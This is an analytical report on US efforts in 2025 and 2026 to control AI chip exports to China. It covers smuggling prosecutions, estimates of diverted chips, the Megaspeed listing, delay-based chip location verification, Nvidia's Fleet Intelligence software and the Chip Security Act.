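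On 22 July Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said on X that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300s, chips from Nvidia's Blackwell line, and had also used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (*Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). He also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, meaning that it had trained its Kimi K3 model on the outputs of an American model. *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) identifies the American model as Claude Fable 5.

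Kratsios presented all of this as wrongdoing, but the two claims about chips differ legally. Unless BIS had granted a licence, Moonshot could have acquired GB300 servers only if someone broke US export rules. Using GB300s that a Thai company owned was lawful at the time, if the company had bought them properly and knew of no weapons or military-intelligence use. Kratsios did not name the company or give a number of chips, and he said only that K3 was "likely" trained there. The distillation claim also complicates the case for restricting compute, because if Moonshot learned much of what it needed from Fable's answers, it could have trained K3 with fewer chips than a developer starting from scratch.

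A few days later, the enforcement arm of BIS began reviewing how Chinese AI companies get access to Nvidia chips abroad. Stanciuc (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that the office was drawing up two lists, one of countries with black markets that send restricted chips into China and one of countries where Chinese companies use the chips remotely.

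The second list was unusual work for an enforcement team, because renting compute offshore was not an offence. While Chinese models were clearly behind, officials could treat offshore rental as a gap that did little harm yet. After K3 came close to the best American models, they needed to know how much of its compute had been rented offshore, and BIS had no customer records to consult. Commerce had shelved a draft rule restricting chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand, and Kratsios had not coordinated his post with the department.

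Stanciuc writes that K3 showed Chinese firms could still legally access Blackwell chips. The model alone does not show this, because nobody can tell from benchmark scores which chips a developer used or where they were. The evidence that they were in Thailand is a statement by one White House official, who may have had intelligence he could not publish. Even if he was right, the government made the claim public only after K3 was released.

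It was also unclear what BIS could do with the second list. Stanciuc reports doubts about whether an agency whose powers were built around the movement of goods could regulate cloud contracts. Tan thinks BIS could already restrict foreign data centres by attaching conditions to chip export licences, and had chosen not to. But sales to Thailand and Malaysia did not require a licence, so BIS could not attach conditions to them in this way. *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* (Wang, 2026) reports that by the end of August Washington was considering restrictions on remote use itself, which would mean more compliance work for providers in Southeast Asia.

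### The rush to reserve chips

Chinese companies expected restrictions too. Reuters' *Exclusive-Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (12 November 2026) reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that the companies were trying to reserve Nvidia capacity outside China. A major Chinese cloud provider had discussed internally whether to reserve some, other companies had contacted data-centre operators, and smaller AI labs were considering approaching large providers in Southeast Asia.

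The immediate cause was a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that has denied diverting chips to China. The companies feared that the scandal would help the Remote Access Security Act pass the Senate. Reuters' sources described enquiries and internal discussions but did not identify any signed contracts, so the report is better evidence that the companies were alarmed than that they obtained more compute.

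The companies were watching the Senate, but BIS filed its own rule four days later without waiting for it to act. Reserving a large cluster usually takes longer than that, so most companies that started in November were probably too late to have chips running before the rule took effect on the 19th.

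## Smuggled and diverted chips: cases and estimates up to late 2026

Before November 2026, a Chinese developer could mostly rent chips abroad lawfully, but sending the same chips to China without a licence was a crime. By mid-November, US prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six investigations with smuggling semiconductors worth billions of dollars, according to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). The court cases are good evidence of how chips leave their declared route but much weaker evidence of how many do, because they include only detected schemes. Estimates of the total run from about 10,000 chips in one year to more than a million over several years.

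### From the declared buyer to China

In most of the cases, someone orders servers from an American seller and names a company in Southeast Asia as the user. The servers arrive there and leave again for China under different paperwork. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, finds the same route in four federal cases since 2025.

The first shipment often needed no licence, because US rules did not restrict ordinary buyers in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand until November 2026. The crime was lying about who would use the servers and sending them on, usually from places where no US officials were watching.

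The largest case became public in March 2026. In the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, prosecutors accuse three people of conspiring to divert servers to China: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of an American server manufacturer; a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) notes that the manufacturer is widely believed to be Super Micro Computer (Supermicro). Prosecutors allege that Liaw and the manager directed a Southeast Asian company to order servers as if for its own use. The company allegedly bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025, then had servers repackaged and sent to China.

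The only amount that prosecutors specify as diverted is at least $510 million in servers, all between late April and mid-May 2025. China Economic Review gives $2.5 billion as the value of the technology that the men conspired to divert, but that is the value of what the company bought. At the average server prices that SemiAnalysis calculates from trade data, $510 million would buy about 9,000 to 12,000 chips. In 90 days, a single cluster of 10,000 H100s could do more than nine times the computing that DeepSeek needed to train V3, but nobody has said publicly whether the diverted servers ended up in one place.

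Those few weeks came just before 15 May 2025, when exporters were due to start complying with the AI diffusion rule. The timing is consistent with a rush to beat the deadline, but prosecutors give no reason for the surge.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to three conspiracy counts and to obstruction of justice. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and his trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027, according to Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026). The manager was still a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Supermicro put two employees on leave and dropped the contractor.

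In October 2026 the FBI arrested Greg Lui, who owns a technology company near Los Angeles. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) describes a three-count indictment over servers that he allegedly sent to China through third countries with false paperwork. An FBI official said the buyer was the Chinese government. *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* (Uko, 2026) identifies the third countries as Malaysia and Singapore.

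Two cases from late 2025 were smaller. In one, a Houston company and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling, and officials detained two other businessmen and seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash (the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*). In the other, prosecutors in Florida charged four people with conspiring to export Nvidia chips to China (the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*).

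In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over server sales worth about $390 million. Prosecutors said the men had lied to the suppliers about who would use the servers, which went on to Malaysia. Singapore could bring the case without enforcing American export rules, because lying to a supplier is a crime in Singapore wherever the goods end up. A host country can therefore prosecute some diversion without chip controls of its own.

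| Case | Made public | Value | Status by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro-linked servers | March 2026 | $2.5 billion bought, at least $510 million diverted | One guilty plea, one trial due in March 2027, one defendant last reported as a fugitive |
| Lui | October 2026 | More than $300 million | Arrested and charged |
| Orders in the name of Thai companies | March 2026 | About $170 million for the main order, never completed | Three people charged |
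| Houston company | December 2025 | More than $50 million seized | Company and owner pleaded guilty |
| Florida group | November 2025 | Not given | Four people charged |
| ALX Solutions, California | August 2025 | At least 20 shipments | Charges brought |
| Singapore fraud case | February 2025 | About $390 million | Three people charged |

The official count of 17 defendants probably comes from the six American cases. Apart from the guilty pleas, everything in those cases is still an allegation.

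### How people noticed

Investigators found the ALX Solutions shipments by comparing shipping and payment records. The company had exported chips since October 2022, the month of the first US controls, and had sent at least 20 shipments to freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia. Companies in Hong Kong and China, not the forwarders, paid for them, and one Chinese company sent $1 million in January 2024, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Chinese Nationals Used US Firm to Illegally Export Chip Tech to China* (2025). Payment by a company other than the recipient is an obvious warning sign, but shipping and payment records are kept in different places, and the exports continued until July 2025.

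The sellers themselves stopped the Thai orders. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes an October 2023 order for 750 servers, 600 of which contained controlled chips. The buyer certified that none would go to China and paid more than $20 million in advance. During a compliance review in January 2024, he asked the seller to copy two associates on emails. The seller noticed that one of them had a company in China and that nobody from the Thai company was copied. In February the chip designer tried to verify the Thai user and could not. The order fell through, as did another for 500 servers that the same man placed that April in the name of a different Thai company.

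Nvidia and Supermicro also tipped off federal investigators, according to The Daily Signal's account of the criminal complaint. Nvidia told CRN that the case showed its checks worked well (*US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*), and here they did. But the accused were outsiders with a weak cover story. In the Supermicro-linked case, two of the accused worked for the manufacturer and allegedly helped prepare the false documents that got the orders past its compliance staff. Nvidia was further removed from those orders, and Patel notes that it has repeatedly said it cannot see what happens to hardware after it leaves authorised channels.

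The manufacturer in that case audited its Southeast Asian customer in August 2025, about three months after the $510 million in servers had gone to China. According to prosecutors, the inspectors were meant to see thousands of non-working replicas. The defendants later set up some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection. An inspector who only counted boxes could have found the right number. Switching on a sample of the machines would be a much better test, and the chip location checks that companies and legislators have proposed might be too.

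More than two years passed between the seller's doubts about the Thai order and the arrests in March 2026. The delay mattered little because the order never shipped, but if the servers had reached China, their owner could have completed eight 90-day training runs before anyone appeared in court.

### Three pathways in public records

The American research group C4ADS (2026) looked for diversion in Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers, without relying on prosecutors. In *Covert Compute*, published in September, it described three pathways.

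The first pathway is direct purchase by Chinese universities and research institutes. Between July 2025 and January 2026 they bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. They bought the chips through companies without proper credentials, as small items in contracts worth millions. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry. Fifty-six chips would fill seven servers. Even if one institute had owned all of them and each matched an H100, repeating DeepSeek's V3 training run would have taken nearly five years. This pathway matters more for military research on smaller models than for frontier training.

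C4ADS also traced 50 shipments of restricted chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, an average of $268,000 each, which is far less than the $300 million in the Lui case. C4ADS writes that its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, since it counted only chips that the documents mention explicitly. Shipments with vague or false descriptions would be missing from the count.

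The remaining pathway is opaque ownership. C4ADS examines Megaspeed, whose ultimate owners may have ties to China. These possible ties are a reason to scrutinize the company, but unlike a shipment record, they are not evidence that any chip went missing.

Some chips may also be sold lawfully inside the United States first, where a Chinese-owned company can buy them without an export taking place. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports that CBS News found some such companies had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia. Whether such a sale broke the law would depend on who received the chips and where they went. Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis believe that reexports from the United States are the largest source of restricted chips in China. If they are right, watching Southeast Asian importers would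 miss many of the restricted chips that reach China.

### Megaspeed and Apex

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company in the Nvidia scandal, was once part of a Chinese gaming business. Bloomberg counted at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware that its affiliates imported up to November 2025, and called it the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to Liang (2026), in *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. At SemiAnalysis's average prices, that sum would cover about 80,000 to 105,000 chips, although some of the money probably went on networking equipment. The official record of the case is short:

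- In 2024 the Commerce Department noticed suspicious activity and opened an investigation into possible export violations.
- In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The same month, BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected the company in person and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.
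- On 23 November 2026 BIS filed a rule, FR Doc. 2026-23999, adding Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List.

The Departments of Commerce and Justice set out the first three steps in their joint statement of 16 November. They did not publish the inspectors' findings and referred only to criminal conduct that "may have occurred".

BIS made no finding of diversion in the listing either. It acted "because of the significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved" in diversion, according to the rule as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). BIS will normally refuse licences to supply the seven listed companies, which are Megaspeed, its parent Swiftdata, four subsidiaries and Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that Alibaba owns. Liang reports that Apex had a financial arrangement with one of the Megaspeed subsidiaries.

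Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous" and promised to "seek all legal avenues" (Liang, 2026, *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*). It said Apex had "never diverted" restricted chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*). Megaspeed also denies diverting chips to China. Before the listing, it said it had cooperated with US inspections and hired an American law firm for a "comprehensive census" of its chips (CNA, 2026, *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*). Megaspeed did not answer the Straits Times's questions about the listing. Investigations in Singapore and the United States were still open in late November.

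BIS has a practical reason to accept a low standard of proof. It can't look for chips inside China, so requiring proof of diversion would protect the most successful smugglers. But a company can lose access to American goods over something it has not done, and Alibaba has a fair complaint if BIS never shows it the evidence. If the proposed census finds nearly all the imported chips in data centres outside China, the case for physical diversion will be weak. Because Megaspeed is paying for the census, the result would be more convincing if BIS or the Singapore authorities could check it.

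Under the headquarters test, exporters needed a licence to supply Megaspeed if its ultimate parent is in China, even if a full count showed that every chip stayed in Malaysia. The public register is of limited help in identifying that parent. It lists one Singaporean as the sole director of both Megaspeed and Swiftdata. Alice Huang was a director only from March to November 2023, Liang writes, yet US officials described her as chief executive when they interviewed her in June 2025. The Straits Times visited Swiftdata's registered address in November 2026 and found an interior design firm.

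BIS listed Megaspeed 17 months after the inspection. Public pressure probably explains the timing better than any new discovery. News of Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's close ties to Alice Huang had come out earlier that month, and AsiaOne's *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that the listing followed criticism from lawmakers and administration officials. The criminal investigation may also have produced evidence that prosecutors have not made public.

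By then, Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed. The listing went further by also covering other suppliers, related companies and goods such as spare parts. Telecompaper's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary in chip crackdown* describes the listing as tightening the companies' access to US technology. It does not disable chips they already have or require them to disclose who uses those chips, although Malaysia has since advised its data centres about the listed companies.

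### How many chips

The Supermicro-linked and Lui cases together involve at least $810 million of allegedly diverted servers, or about 14,000 to 19,000 chips at SemiAnalysis's prices. That is a reasonable minimum if the allegations are true. The total must be higher, but estimates of how much higher depend heavily on the method.

In June 2025 Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Their report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, gives a wide range because the evidence is mostly press reports and signs of an active black market, so it is easy to read too much into the middle figure.

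Nanos and colleagues instead start from the supply chain, comparing the number of accelerators leaving the countries that make them with the number installed in known data centres outside China. They find that many more left than were installed. Overall, they estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. A small percentage error in either count can cause a large error in the difference between them. If manufacturers had shipped ten million chips and all were installed outside China, undercounting the installed chips by 5% would make half a million seem to be missing.

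Nanos and colleagues support their figure with public trade statistics. If a Taiwanese factory sells a server to a Malaysian company, which sends it on to China, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia because it classifies exports by where they are shipped. China records an import from Taiwan because it classifies imports by where they were made. The gap between their figures is therefore a rough measure of Taiwanese goods that reached China indirectly. China reports importing 75 times as much in servers from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports exporting to China.

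The data are public partly because smugglers are breaking American law. They have much less reason to deceive Chinese customs, unless the Chinese government also wants to keep the chips out.

But the ratio of 75 doesn't measure the volume of trade or establish whether it is illegal. Trade of $75 million against $1 million gives the same ratio as $75 billion against $1 billion. Goods also travel through third countries for ordinary commercial reasons. Most importantly, the customs code covers general-purpose servers, which need no licence for export to China, as Nanos and colleagues acknowledge. It would also cover servers with AI chips that Nvidia may lawfully sell to China.

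Nanos and colleagues cite the price as evidence that the trade is mostly in AI servers. Dividing value by units gives an average of $350,000 to $450,000 for the Indonesian and Malaysian trade, and this average rose sharply in 2026. If an ordinary server costs $20,000 and an AI server $450,000, about 77% of the units would have to be AI servers to produce an average of $350,000, and they would account for nearly all the value. This is strong evidence if a "unit" is always one server, but exporters may sometimes declare a whole rack as one unit, and a rack of 40 ordinary servers at $10,000 each would be worth $400,000. The sharp rise in 2026 is harder to explain that way, unless exporters changed how they declared their goods. The statistics are good evidence of a large indirect trade in AI servers, but Nanos and colleagues overstate their reliability by calling them "infallible".

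They find at least $11 billion of such trade in the public figures for 2026, which would be about 200,000 to 250,000 chips at their prices. To compare this with 1.5 gigawatts, it is necessary to assume how much power each chip uses. For an H100 and its share of the server, that is 1.275 kilowatts:

1,500,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.275 kilowatts per chip ≈ 1.18 million H100s

A server with eight B200s draws up to about 14.3 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would run fewer chips, about 840,000, but with more total computing power. If the 1.5 gigawatts also includes cooling and other overheads equal to 30% of the servers' own power, the earlier estimate falls to about 900,000 chips and the B200 estimate to about 650,000.

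| Method | Period | Approximate number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Value of servers allegedly diverted in two US cases | Mostly 2025 for the larger case | 14,000 to 19,000 |
| CNAS, from reports and market evidence | 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand, middle estimate 140,000 |
| Public trade statistics in Nanos and colleagues | 2026 | 200,000 to 250,000, if all were AI servers |
| Supply-chain estimate in Nanos and colleagues | Total to late 2026 | 650,000 to 1.2 million |

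The last two estimates are compatible, but the public trade figures for 2026 account for only about a sixth to a third of the 1.5 gigawatts. The rest would have to come from earlier years, from reexports out of the United States, or from shipments known only through SemiAnalysis's private sources, which outsiders can't check. The CNAS estimate does not contradict the larger total either, since three years at 140,000 chips would make 420,000, and smuggling could easily have grown since 2024.

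For compute oversight, the number of chips in one place matters more than the total. Even the lowest estimate in the table is ten times what a developer needs to repeat the V3 run in a little over three months. Smuggled chips could therefore support a model of that class whichever estimate is right, though the total does affect how many developers in China could train at the frontier. Reaching 10²⁶ operations in 90 days takes 32,500 H100s in one cluster, and a million smuggled chips scattered among universities and small companies might not include a cluster of that size.

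### Inspectors on the ground

BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia in 2025, according to CNAS. Export control officers visit foreign companies to confirm that controlled goods, including chips, are at their declared locations. If Megaspeed had spent all of its $4.6 billion on eight-chip servers, it would have bought at least 10,000. An officer who spent one minute reading each server's serial number would need more than four working weeks for this one customer.

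Dennis also describes BIS's budget as a fraction of the money involved in the smuggling cases. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice point instead to results, including an eighteenfold increase in monetary penalties over the Biden administration. That figure covers all export control cases, and a few large fines can raise it, so it is better evidence that BIS punishes the companies it catches than that it catches more of them.

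More officers would help, but they would still depend on local cooperation like BIS had from Singaporean law enforcement at Megaspeed. In the Thai case, sellers were a cheaper and faster safeguard than officers, because they already had the buyer's emails and could refuse to ship. Sellers have less incentive to refuse when a sale is worth billions and the warning signs are subtle, and a buyer they turn away can try another seller.

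In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved some checks to before shipment. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. India, through which C4ADS traced some of its 50 shipments, is not on the list.

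## Attempts to locate and track chips after export, 2025 and 2026

After an AI chip is exported, the US government relies mostly on paperwork and occasional visits to track it. Export filings show how many chips a buyer has received in total, but not how many it still has. Avellar and Grunewald point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) that BIS's general record-keeping rules do not require an inventory either. An inspector may therefore arrive without a list of the chips that should be in the building.

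Many chips are also resold before they reach their final user. Nvidia and the server makers sell partly through a few large distributors, which supply many more small resellers around the world. Nvidia isn't responsible for what a reseller does with the chips unless it knows that the reseller intends to divert them.

Avellar and Grunewald rate document checks as a weak safeguard because even a moderately capable smuggler can forge papers. They rate site inspections highly, but inspections take a lot of staff. They doubt that the $450 million the Trump administration has requested for BIS in 2027 would be enough. In 2025 and 2026, Nvidia and some members of Congress turned to the cheaper idea of having chips report their own location.

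### Measuring distance by delay

BIS had already suggested in the diffusion rule that operators could use signal delay to show that their chips had not left the country. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes an exchange between the chip and a "landmark" server, a machine in a known place:

1. The manufacturer builds a unique secret key into each chip.
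2. The landmark server sends the chip a new random number and starts a timer.
3. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back.
4. The server stops the timer and checks the signature, which only that chip could have produced.
5. The server calculates the furthest the signal could have travelled in that time.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no further away than:

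200 km per millisecond × 10 milliseconds ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

If a chip's reply to a server in Singapore takes 10 milliseconds round trip, a cautious inspector would allow for a distance of up to 1,500 km. This covers the possibility of a radio link, which is faster than fibre, at nearly 300 km per millisecond. The chip is probably closer, because it also needs some time to sign the reply. The Chinese mainland is more than 2,000 km from Singapore, so the reply rules it out whether the signal travels by fibre or radio.

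| Round trip to a server in Singapore | Furthest distance by fibre | Furthest distance by radio | Rules out the Chinese mainland? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km | Yes |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km | Yes |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km | Only if the signal went by fibre |
| 40 ms | 4,000 km | 6,000 km | No |

A quick reply is hard to fake. A smuggler could use a computer in Singapore to answer for a chip in Shenzhen, but that computer would have to forward the random number to Shenzhen and get the signature back, which would add at least 26 milliseconds by fibre.

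The smuggler could get around this only by taking over the landmark server or extracting the chip's secret key. Extraction is difficult but plausible. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) cites earlier research that used a laser to extract secrets from a chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) argues that better physical protection for the key would make location checks much more trustworthy.

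A slow reply is weak evidence of a chip's location, because the chip may be far away, the network may be busy, or the owner may have added a delay on purpose. An overseer can estimate the location by combining the delays from several servers and comparing them with past measurements. This gives a likely location for the chip rather than a firm limit on its distance, and a smuggler could distort the estimate with a private fibre line that is faster than ordinary internet routes.

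The result is usually precise enough to identify a country, but may not be near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so a reply would have to reach a server there within about a millisecond to confirm that a chip was still in Vietnam. Avellar and Grunewald recommend placing many servers near countries with a high risk of diversion. They estimate that a landmark network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, plus less than $1 million to develop the chip software. That is far less than the value of the servers allegedly diverted in the Supermicro-linked case.

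Researchers have built a rudimentary system for locating H100 chips, and Avellar and Grunewald think a working version could be ready in about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also rates the method as highly feasible but estimates it will take two to four years.

The check works only when a chip is running and connected, so it can't track chips in a warehouse or in transit. It also doesn't show who is using the chip. A server in Malaysia would return the same result whether its customer was a local bank or a developer in Beijing. In the hard-drive case of 2025, every chip would have passed, because the servers were in the Malaysian data centre where the Chinese developer had rented them.

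### Registers and random returns

A smuggler can also keep a chip from replying. A missing reply helps an investigator only if they know that the chip exists and who is supposed to have it. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want BIS to set up a central register of serial numbers and owners. If 600 chips sold to a company in Kuala Lumpur never came online, for example, BIS would have a reason to visit the company.

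Such a register would depend on companies reporting every resale, and foreign resellers and governments might not cooperate. Under the diffusion rule, authorised operators' inventories would have supplied part of the register. Without the rule, BIS would have to start with new exports, and the chips already abroad would be much harder to add.

BIS could also use the register to request specific chips for inspection. The owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to a nearby US embassy or similar office, where staff would check and return it. If a company has secretly moved 10% of its chips, 30 random requests have a 96% chance of including at least one missing chip (1 − 0.9³⁰), regardless of the company's size. If it has moved only 1%, BIS would need about 300 requests for similar odds.

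The burden on honest owners would be small. Avellar and Grunewald cite an operator that already replaced about 0.45% of its 1,056 GPUs a year because of faults. A flight from Shenzhen to Singapore takes only a few hours, which weakens the deadline as a safeguard. Avellar and Grunewald suggest requiring an established courier such as FedEx, which would make it harder to send the chip from the wrong country.

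### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software for monitoring the health of a data centre's chips. An Nvidia official said in The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* that the software could also estimate the chips' location from delays in communicating with Nvidia's servers, about as accurately as other internet services can.

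Nvidia now offers the product, Fleet Intelligence, free to owners of its data-centre chips. A small program that the owner installs on each server sends readings such as temperature, power and utilisation to Nvidia's cloud service. Every day it also collects signed evidence that each chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its configuration. According to Nvidia, this signed check works only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips. Hopper chips such as the H100 and H200, which make up many of the chips already abroad, can send only the other readings.

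On 30 November 2026, a day before its chief executive Jensen Huang faced questions in Congress, Nvidia said it would make the software compulsory for "neoclouds" outside the United States. Neoclouds are cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs. Bloomberg saw the wider compliance programme as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

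Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 chips by then, a fraction of the number that SemiAnalysis estimates has ended up in China. Nvidia did not say how accurately the software had located them or whether any had turned up in the wrong country. Until the new requirement, installation was voluntary, and smugglers were unlikely to install the software. The deployment is therefore good evidence that the software runs at scale, but it does little to show that the software can detect diverted chips.

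Requiring neoclouds to use the software is a better test, because a neocloud that refuses could lose its supply of new chips. But the customer in the Supermicro-linked case allegedly ordered servers as if for its own use, so it might not have counted as a neocloud. Customers use the software to show where their chips are when BIS audits them, and BIS doesn't get a continuous feed.

### The Chip Security Act

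Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who has designed computer chips, told Reuters in May 2025 that much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's products. On 15 May, eight lawmakers from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in the House, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Republican Tom Cotton introduced a Senate version the same month, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The bill's original text gave the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require location verification on advanced chips. Exporters would also have had to tell BIS if someone disabled the verification, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*.

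Nvidia's trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's staff seem to have been more confident. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review interview, quotes Foster as saying that their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment, but its later decision to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers supports Foster's account.

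Trade associations also wanted companies to validate the technology at global scale before any law required it. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Act, called this a catch-22, because the associations were opposing the deployment that would provide the proof. The Fund has the stronger argument on whether the technology can work at all, but there is little public evidence yet on whether it can withstand a well-funded smuggler.

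Supporters' basic argument is that the United States doesn't know where its most important chips go, as Dorsey (2026) put it in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Huang's testimony in December helped their case. According to Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, he admitted that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China but said in his defence that Nvidia did not know.

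By then the bill was weaker. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a new version by voice vote on 26 March 2026, a week after the Supermicro-linked indictment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The new version gave Commerce a year instead of 180 days and let the department choose among several security mechanisms, including location signals, site inspections and written statements from companies. If Commerce chose written statements, the Act would add little to the paperwork that smugglers already forge.

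Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections but does not require them to be random or at short notice. Rehman is not a lawyer, but the replica servers in the Supermicro-linked case show how an owner with time to prepare could mislead inspectors. The version Rehman quotes applies to chips that are exported, reexported or transferred within a country, so chips already installed abroad would apparently escape the requirement unless they moved again.

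In July 2026 senators planned to add the Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. This greatly improved the Act's chances, because Congress passes a defence bill every year. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expected President Trump to sign almost anything included in the defence bill, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

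Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed to attach them to the defense bill. As of 5 December, Congress had not released the final text, and the Act was not law. If it passes that month in the committee's version, Commerce will have until December 2027 to impose the requirement.

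### The dispute over kill switches

Foster's original plan was for regulators to track chips and to stop any chip without a valid licence from starting up. The Chip Security Act adopted only the tracking, but Foster says he will introduce a bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs.

Nvidia says its current software cannot disable anything. "There is no kill switch," it told CNBC in a statement that Vietnam Star reproduced. The program on the customer's server can only read data, and Nvidia has published its code so that customers can verify this.

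Chinese regulators reportedly asked Nvidia for clarification because they worried that location verification could be used for monitoring (Evertiq, 2025). Nvidia denied that its chips had any hidden access, but this does not fully address the worry, because Fleet Intelligence openly sends utilisation and power readings to an American company. Several weeks of steady, heavy use across thousands of chips would suggest a training run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a more private design, in which a chip could prove it was in a permitted area without revealing its location any more precisely.

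Foster's operating licences would be a kill switch in practice, since Washington could stop a chip by refusing to renew its licence. For the first time, the United States could end a training run on chips already installed abroad. But the licences would also give foreign buyers a strong reason to prefer Chinese chips. Anyone who stole the means of issuing licences could shut down data centres or keep smuggled chips running. Beijing was already objecting to the milder bills. In July 2026 it denounced the chip measures in the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

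### Checking what a chip is used for

Methods for checking how customers use chips are less developed than location checks. The methods closest to being ready for use rely on records that cloud providers already keep. Avellar and Grunewald propose audits in which the provider would calculate each customer's total using the formula for training compute, compare the result with its bills, and report it twice a year to BIS or an accredited auditor. A provider that couldn't measure utilisation could estimate it from the power the chips used.

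Avellar and Grunewald think BIS could introduce such audits within about a year. Like the customer checks proposed in 2023, the audits would miss customers who split their work among providers that did not share information. They would also measure only the amount of computing, and 5 × 10²⁴ operations could come from training a language model or from simulating the weather. An auditor could compare the customer's stated purpose with its normal business, but a front company with a plausible business would pass.

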